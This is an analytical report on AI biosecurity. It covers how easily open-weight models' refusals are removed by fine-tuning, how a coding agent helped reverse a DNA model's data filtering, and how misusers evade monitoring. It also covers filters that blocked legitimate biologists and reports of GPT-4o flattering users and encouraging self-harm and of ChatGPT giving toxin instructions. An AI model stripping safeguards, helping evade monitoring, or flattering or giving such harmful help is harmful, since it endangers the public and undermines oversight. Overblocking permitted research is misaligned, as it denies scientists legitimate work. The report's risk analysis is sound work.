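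Anthropic describes the results as preliminary. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering the training data could separate them cleanly. For those abilities, a developer would have to choose between weakening the model for everyone and relying on refusals and filters.

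## Open-weight models whose safeguards can be removed

As the earlier formula shows, restricting a hosted model prevents little uplift if people can download an equally capable open-weight one for free. People can clearly remove the safeguards from open models, but it is less certain how far those models trail hosted ones in biology, because most measurements of the gap cover other subjects.

### Why the provider loses control

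A developer can publish filters along with an open model, but users can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A downloaded copy also doesn't send the developer a record of what people ask, so the developer can't look for suspicious patterns, check who is asking or close an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could detect and ban the scientists misusing Claude in part because it runs the system itself.

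A developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

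The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the model, and users can alter them with further training. Many users lack the skill or incentive to do so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but only one person has to do it and share the result. Casper and colleagues say that people have already modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A novice could use one of these models much as they would use a shared jailbreak, but no developer could patch it.

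According to the same safety report, attackers may also study an open model to find flaws in similar hosted models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor use. An open model could therefore make jailbreaks of hosted models more common, as well as giving attackers a better fallback when hosted models refuse to help.

The largest open models need more computing power than most people own, so many users reach them through hosting companies, which can still filter and log requests. A careful attacker with enough money can avoid this by running the model on private hardware.

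### Tests of removing the safeguards

Steph Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026. The team found the safeguards cheap to remove and judged the models' abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most capable available. Guerra told RAND that obtaining and altering such a model was "within reach of many capable actors", a group that may not include most novices. She gave no figures for the altered models' performance in biology, so her account doesn't show that they were as useful as the originals.

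*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) did measure ability after modification. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 open-weight models and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues' grader. The team counted a modification only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. For every model, they found a modification that met this condition and produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

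Without the limit on lost ability, the results would have been misleading, because a model might answer every harmful request and still be too impaired to be of much help. When the researchers ignored the limit, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

But MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of virology. The researchers' software includes a biology test, but they did not use it for these results. They justify relying on MMLU-Pro by showing that large drops in its scores usually came with drops in mathematics, programming, conversation and following instructions, but they did not include biology in that comparison. The study therefore shows that people can remove a model's refusals while keeping most of its general ability. Most of its biology knowledge probably survives too, but the study did not test this.

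Defences built to resist tampering did little. Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had strengthened in different ways. The most successful method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering, the strengthened model got only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks. One defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but the score was at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack. A developer who tests only against weak attacks could easily overestimate a defence.

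The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes 21 models as leading, but none had more than 8 billion parameters. Preliminary tests on two models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave similar or higher harmfulness scores. The most capable open models are larger still, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* cautions that removing refusals from models of that size is not certain to work and often degrades them.

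### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become if experts modified it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered a hypothetical attacker skilled in machine learning, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could modify such a model but not build one from scratch.

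The researchers trained one version to stop refusing and another to do as well as possible on biology tasks while searching the web. Refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. Their results are better evidence than RAND's account or the Waterloo study that a model can lose its refusals and remain useful to an attacker, because they then measured performance on biology directly.

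They compared the biology-trained version with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used o3 without its refusals, to represent what someone might get by jailbreaking it.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
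| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search |

OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological ability of open models but would not substantially advance it, which contributed to its decision to go ahead. It had also rated o3 below its High threshold, so a model generally weaker than o3 should fall below that threshold too.

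The comparison was uneven because the rival open models received no extra training. With the same training, they would probably have scored higher, narrowing the gap between them and gpt-oss. This supports OpenAI's claim that releasing gpt-oss added little, but it also means that the study understates how dangerous the models already available could be.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training data was limited, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. Restoring those documents may not have helped much, since gpt-oss did about as well at biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on twice as much biology data.

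In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, AI help more than tripled novices' accuracy, and o3 was one of the models they used. If a modified gpt-oss is about as good as o3, some of that help has been free to download since August 2025.

### Judging each release against the last

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could raise the available capability to High or Critical levels without any single release making a clear jump. In a hypothetical case, the best open model gives a novice a 1% chance of success, and each new release multiplies that chance by 1.15. The first release raises it to only 1.15%, but after ten releases it is about 4%. Each developer could still reasonably call its own model's contribution marginal.

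Developers can also use each other's releases to justify their own. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls OpenAI's approach "a moving target" and reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for the next release. A company can therefore compare its model with free alternatives that nobody has tested properly and conclude that it adds almost nothing to what is already available.

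A fixed limit would stop this drift. The comparison with o3 partly worked as a fixed limit, because OpenAI defines High relative to the tools of 2021, so the criticism applies less to the gpt-oss decision than to a purely marginal test. But once a rival has released a model above the limit, stopping the next company from matching it prevents very little harm. To be effective, a limit would have to bind the first developer to reach it, which might be in any of several countries.

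Few developers do enough testing to apply either standard. RAND's *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open models and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

### How far behind open models are

Open models lag behind the best closed models, whose parameters developers keep private, as with the hosted models discussed so far. Epoch AI estimates that an open model takes about four months to match what the best closed model could already do, in an analysis cited by *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing models' refusals. In 2024, Epoch estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. Casper and colleagues estimated 6 to 12 months in March 2026, but they relied on sources from 2024 and 2025.

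The gap also varies around its average. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead a few months later, and a DeepSeek update then narrowed the gap again. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model after a hosted one refuses therefore loses more capability just after a major closed release.

Epoch's estimate is for general ability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months, but only for cybersecurity. There are good reasons not to apply that figure to biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter. Software can check whether a hacking task succeeded, so developers can train models on huge numbers of such tasks, and customers pay for the programming skill involved.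 Practical virology depends more on scattered facts and laboratory experience, and some developers remove part of that material from the training text. In the gpt-oss study, however, extra training raised scores substantially on many biology tests and hardly at all in cybersecurity.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, so an attacker would have had few safeguards to remove. The summary gives no separate capability figure for biology, so the comparison is only suggestive for that subject.

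Open-weight models generally seem to refuse dangerous biology questions less often than closed models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 open and closed models from ten developers. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no open-weight model came close to the highest rates. The test measures how often models refuse, so it doesn't show which models would have given useful answers.

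OpenAI treated GPT-5's biological ability as High in August 2025 as a precaution, and if SaferAI's finding is right, open models have probably passed that level. But Guerra told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Open models may therefore match hosted models from a year ago but still lack the abilities that would worry experts most.

### Coding agents and specialist models

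Besides open language models, attackers can download published specialist models trained on DNA or proteins, which take more expertise to use. People who study the risk used to say that chatbots "raise the floor" by helping novices, while specialist models "raise the ceiling" by helping experts design something worse. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, published by the research organisation GovAI, argues that coding agents are blurring this division. These AI systems write and run software over many steps, and could help a less skilled person operate a specialist model, remove its safeguards or build a new one.

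Of these, operating such models is the best supported. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND. They found that the agents could carry out the first steps of using biological tools, and called for further tests of whether agents can design anything with them.

Lukosiute tried to restore some of what the developers of Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, had left out of its training as a safeguard. She had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. Using Anthropic's coding agent, which never refused, she finished in a weekend in March 2026 for about $760. Other researchers had already shown that retraining could reverse this safeguard, but her work showed that someone without their biological knowledge could do it.

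The restored ability was modest. Righetti and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so pure guessing gives 4. On viral sequences used in the retraining, perplexity fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On similar sequences the model had not seen, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, a drop that could be due to chance. The team thinks the altered model adds little risk, because better models are already public. They had the benefit of later published research, ran no comparison without the agent, and relied on a person who understood AI well.

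They are concerned about what happens as both kinds of model improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises a similar concern, that agents may help users restore withheld abilities or imitate a restricted tool from published material. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers have sometimes cited data filtering to justify open release, which is a weaker justification if more people can reverse the filtering.

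Building a new harmful model might be harder, because it could require data that doesn't exist yet. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public database it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. If data is also the main obstacle to dangerous abilities, agents that write better software won't remove it. They think data is likely the main obstacle but aren't certain, so they want governments to protect new data on dangerous viruses and make DNA screening mandatory. They also want developers to offer powerful specialist models through trusted access.

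The experiment by Righetti and colleagues suggests that restrictions on hosted models can still matter once open models exist. The agent that helped remove an open model's safeguard was itself a hosted product, so Anthropic could have blocked or logged the work. The researchers recommend that providers try to do this, though they expect it to be hard to tell harmful programming from legitimate programming. This protection too would last only until open models became as good at programming as the hosted agent.

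### Pointless, or a few months gained

Some people conclude from this that restricting hosted models is pointless, because attackers will use a modified open model instead. This argument is persuasive for tasks that open models already do well enough. Someone who needs a standard method explained gains almost nothing from a better model, so withholding it does almost nothing to stop them.

This argument is less persuasive where the newest models can do something that older ones can't. Models from mid-2025 often gave novices the wrong genetic sequences, and at least one 2026 model corrected such a mistake. When progress is this fast, a model that is a few months ahead can give advice that works where an older model's advice would fail.

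The other conclusion is that restrictions hold back the newest abilities for those few months, which gives time to build other defences. How much this delay helps depends on how soon those defences will be ready. Suppose hosted models reach some dangerous ability in February 2027, open models match them in June, and effective DNA screening starts in January 2029. Without restrictions on hosted models, the ability would be widely available for 23 months before the screening worked. Perfect restrictions would cut that to 19 months, a reduction of about 17%. If the screening were ready in August 2027, the same four-month delay would cut the period from six months to two.

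RAND expects some of its proposed defences to take years, so the less favourable case is more realistic unless governments have already started. A company that restricts its models for ten years still delays each ability by only about four months, although it keeps the most advanced help out of general reach throughout that time.

Governments could try to lengthen the delay by restricting open models too, but the drawbacks would be considerable. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote in July 2026 that open models have "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit them, arguing that they help defenders and let outsiders find flaws. Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the tampering study, also considers open models essential to research and accountability. Any new rule would affect only future releases, and one country's rule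 would not bind developers in another.

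## What deployment records show about misuse and blocked research

Companies that host models can see what their customers ask, so their records are the most direct evidence of how often people seek help with biological weapons and how often filters block ordinary scientists. Outsiders have seen very little of these records, mostly through one newspaper investigation and the companies' own announcements.

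### What people asked ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described ChatGPT conversations in which experts had found "dangerously accurate" answers, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*. Hundreds of people around the world had asked about making poisons or biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) adds that, according to OpenAI, most of the questions were about poisons. Poisons can kill but can't spread from person to person, so fewer people asked about anything that could start an epidemic than the headlines suggest.

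A Romanian summary of the investigation, *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, reports that users asked how to spread a pathogen through the air and how to alter a virus to resist a vaccine, and that the chatbot gave instructions. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that, according to OpenAI employees, even high-school biology students could follow some of the guides. But a guide that seems easy to follow can still fail in a laboratory, as many of Active Site's participants found with much more innocent tasks.

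Pearl dates the conversations to the summer of 2025, The Decoder to the period since then, and the Romanian report to early 2026. Because the summaries give different dates, nobody can calculate a rate from the total, which also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice.

The users' intentions are unknown as well. According to the Romanian report, the newspaper could not tell whether they wanted to make weapons or were testing the chatbot's limits. Pearl thinks the investigation strongly implies that they were real users, not company testers, but real users might also have asked out of curiosity. It is unclear whether anyone acted on the answers.

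A total in the hundreds is therefore consistent with very different levels of danger. If each of 500 such users had a 1% chance of seriously planning an attack, at least one almost certainly would be. With a 0.1% chance each, the probability would be about 39%. Nothing published about the conversations shows which figure is closer, or whether both are far too high.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* says that OpenAI banned the accounts but did not tell the police, citing people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Journal. The company says it reports a conversation when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm. ChatGPT reportedly explained in detail how to make a toxin to one user, who then mentioned wanting to kill his parents. OpenAI did not report him either. The rule seems meant for cases like this, although OpenAI may have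 had reasons to think the threat was not credible.

US law does not generally require companies to report such conversations. The companies argue that flexibility lets them deal with threats without disrupting legitimate work. A duty to report every alarming question would also lead companies to report many students and novelists to the police. But if a company bans a user without referring them to the police, the user keeps the answers and can open another account or try another chatbot.

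The Decoder also reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, even though employees had kept finding problematic answers after the release.

### The cases Anthropic published

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and propaganda. Five of its case studies concern biological research that could help someone develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

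In all five cases, according to an NBC News account quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a country it had banned, or found that they had deliberately hidden their location and identity, or both. One group worked through another company's platform and tried to have Claude complete a grant application for research on repeatedly mutating a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said it blocked the attempts. McPhillips reports in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that other examples included possible gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to study them.

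These users look much more like trained biologists or employees of a state programme than like the novices most safety tests focus on. This fits the view of Jens Kuhn and Gustavo Palacios, who worried most about experienced people. But Anthropic describes its case studies as the most notable ones it found, not as typical misuse. Its methods may also be better at detecting people who evade a regional ban than beginners who ask two questions and give up.

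The cases also offer a hint about marginal uplift. These researchers went to some trouble to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it unmonitored, presumably because they thought Claude was better or at least more convenient. If it was only more convenient, blocking them hindered their work little.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic did not name the researchers or institutions, and Reuters, in The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), reports that the findings met some scepticism. It would be odd for a secret weapons programme to write a grant application, though a state could fund weapons research under an ordinary heading. Anthropic also benefits from looking vigilant. The evasion is stronger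 evidence, but a scientist in a banned country might hide their location just to use a product that colleagues abroad can buy.

None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. Their stricter safeguards may have discouraged misuse, but the absence of cases is weak evidence either way, because Fable 5 was available for less than three of the nine months that the report covers and Anthropic could have missed cases.

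OpenAI's threat report for the same summer, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers propaganda, so it contains no comparable account of biological misuse.

Criminal cases could show what people do after using a chatbot. In the clearest case, police in India arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to attack crowded areas of major cities with a toxin. Inc. cites a report in The Indian Express that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. This shows that he used a chatbot, but not that he learned anything from it that he couldn't have learned elsewhere, and a doctor already has more relevant training than most people. The case does show that chat records can help investigators after an arrest, even if no filter stopped the user.

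### What monitoring adds, and who can avoid it

Monitoring can connect many exchanges, whereas a filter checks only one at a time. A question about a virus or a login from an unexpected country may look like ordinary research on its own. It is much more suspicious when the same user hides their location, disguises their purpose and keeps returning to the same dangerous subject. McPhillips reports that the users in Anthropic's five cases had both got round regional controls and tried to obscure the purpose of their research.

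A provider that finds such a user can close the account, use the conversations to improve its filters and warn other companies or the authorities. Anthropic says it did all of these in the cases it reported, sharing intelligence "where appropriate". Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company also removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude. An attacker who needs many tries may therefore lose the account before succeeding.

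However, losing one account may not matter much. Companies trying to copy Anthropic's models by collecting their answers use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. An individual would need only a few. Someone can also use a model through another company's product, as the grant applicants did, and the model's developer may know which product it is but not who is using it.

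IBTimes UK reports that the Journal's investigation also found similar requests on Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. If some of the same people used more than one of these models, each company might not have known.

Privacy also limits monitoring, because companies that handle medical or commercial secrets often don't want an AI provider to keep their conversations. Anthropic lets some customers use its models without data retention. But it normally requires 30-day retention for its Mythos models so that it can monitor them for safety, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A weapons project could last much longer, so a provider that kept nothing else could lose the early questions before later ones made them look suspicious. It could still keep notes on accounts it had already flagged.

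Anthropic is introducing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the conversations on its own cloud systems, where automated monitoring checks them, and by default the customer's staff do any human review. This could work well for a drug company with one rogue employee, but it would work badly if the organisation itself wanted to misuse the model, as a state-backed institute might.

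### Fable 5 and its biology filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. When a filter flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and AI researchers quickly objected when they learned about the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

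At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, VKTR reported. That figure covers all filters and all types of user. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, acknowledges that the model launched "with almost all biology queries blocked". Both statements can be true if few sessions involved biology. For example, if 2% of sessions contained a biology question and the filter caught nearly all of them, biology would add only about two percentage points to the overall rate. Biologists would still meet the filters in almost every session, even if programmers rarely did.

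Anthropic says it accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and because building a narrower filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also says Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". This is a claim of marginal uplift, and if true it would justify a good deal of inconvenience, but the post does not give the measurements behind it. Anthropic's expert exercises with Mythos 5, the same model without these filters, lend the claim some support, but the exercises were small and the model's plans contained serious errors.

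The post cites state weapons programmes as one reason for caution. Anthropic's five cases suggest that some state-linked researchers do want help from hosted models, but they don't show that refusing that help would hold a programme back for long.

Anthropic narrowed the filter by describing harmless uses in more detail in the filter's constitution, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the filter. It then checked that the new version would still "generally" catch harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

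The company later described the same figure differently in *Made with Fable 5.1*, reporting that the filters fire 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. This is a narrower claim than an 85% cut in all biology blocks. Suppose 80 of every 100 blocked requests had been simple health or school questions and 20 had come from professional researchers. Unblocking 85% of the simple questions would leave 32 blocks, a 68% reduction, and none of the researchers would benefit. Both descriptions can be roughly right only if professional questions made up a very small share of the original blocks.

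Anthropic has not published how many harmful requests the old and new filters missed. The new filter may simply recognize harmless questions more accurately, in which case the earlier blocks hindered users without improving security. If it also lets some dangerous requests through, some of the 85% helped protect against misuse. The first explanation seems more likely because the permitted questions are about things like symptoms and laboratory results, but outsiders can't confirm it.

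### What stayed blocked

After the August change, Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the same restriction.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, which is identical to Fable 5.1 apart from its safeguards, give some idea of what researchers were missing. The model designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, a common first step in developing a drug, and two outside organisations tested the designs in laboratories. Nearly half worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical. A public user who asked Fable 5.1 for the same help would have got an answer from an Opus model instead.

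How much that user loses depends on how good the Opus model is. On a later protein-design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5, from the supposedly weaker line, therefore outscored Mythos 5.1, which was released in the same month. If a model that good answered, a scientist or an attacker sent to it would lose little. To withhold the ability, Anthropic would have to filter Opus too, which would leave scientists no comparable model among its public products.

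The same difficulty had already arisen by August, when Fable's fallback model was Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable can, but it also treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Sending a dangerous question to Opus 5 therefore prevents help with known weapons only if Opus 5's own safeguards work.

The most troubling report of blocked work comes from The Next Web, which said that researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were blocked while working with information on pathogens during the hantavirus outbreak. Delays in an outbreak can lead to deaths, so even a short interruption could matter. But it is unclear which model the researchers used, so the incident can't be counted against Fable's filters in particular. It is also unclear how many requests failed or whether the researchers soon found the information another way.

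Anthropic's safeguards also hurt it commercially. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of its interventions, which included the hacking filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A provider that loses legitimate customers to a less careful rival can no longer monitor their requests, and may come under pressure to loosen its safeguards.

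In June 2026, the US government restricted the use of Anthropic's new models abroad, and Anthropic blocked international access. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes the action as an attempt to avert a hacking crisis, and dozens of security specialists warned that it could weaken American cyber defences. The biology filters did not cause the disruption, so it is not evidence that they were too weak or too strong.

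### Vetting people as well as questions

A researcher tried ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek while seeking to help develop a Lassa fever vaccine, after Nigeria's government asked for proposals. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher describes running into safeguards and asks whether a model could determine that a user's intentions are good. It often can't do so from the text of a question alone, because designing a vaccine requires detailed knowledge of the virus and an attacker can claim to be designing one.

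Trusted access relies on checking who the user is. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives professional researchers Mythos models with filters suited to their work and keeps the other safeguards in place. Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August, that it had enrolled the first participants. At the start of September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, life scientists could apply for access.

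OpenAI selects applicants to its Rosalind Biodefense programme partly by whether their work is for pandemic defence. A narrow purpose makes it easier to judge whether an applicant belongs and to notice when their requests no longer fit. It also excludes a cancer researcher whose work involves similar biology.

Neither company has said much publicly about how it checks applicants. One possible method is the one Anthropic uses for its discounted plan for scientists, which does not unlock any restricted biology. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institution proves their position and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. This is quick and relies on checks the institution has already made, but it means trusting the laboratory head's choice of colleagues.

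Such checks would probably have approved Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 letters, because he had the credentials a scheme would look for. Some of the users in Anthropic's biology cases might also have had genuine scientific posts, and a government that wanted access could supply a real institution. Vetting makes it harder for outsiders to get access, but the main obstacle for an insider is what the provider notices after granting it. The schemes therefore need close monitoring, because their filters are looser.

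Criminals can avoid vetting by stealing access from a vetted user. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals who broke into companies and stole the digital keys that let software use an AI account. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The companies they stole from were not members of a biology access scheme, but a key stolen from a vetted laboratory would be more useful to someone seeking help with a weapon.

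The risk of account theft grows with the number of accounts. Suppose each account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 18% with 200 accounts and about 86% with 2,000. Most thieves would have no interest in biology, and a provider can make theft harder by tying access to particular devices or networks. Still, a company that wants to serve most of the world's biologists should expect some accounts to be stolen.

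Keeping the scheme small avoids some of this but shuts out more legitimate scientists. A large American drug company can spare staff to complete an application and satisfy a security review, but a small laboratory may not be able to, and one outside the United States could not join Anthropic's scheme when Mythos 5.1 was released. Lassa fever is endemic in West Africa, so some of the researchers with the strongest reason to study it could be among the last to get the best model. Both those researchers and an attacker could use an open-weight model without presenting credentials.
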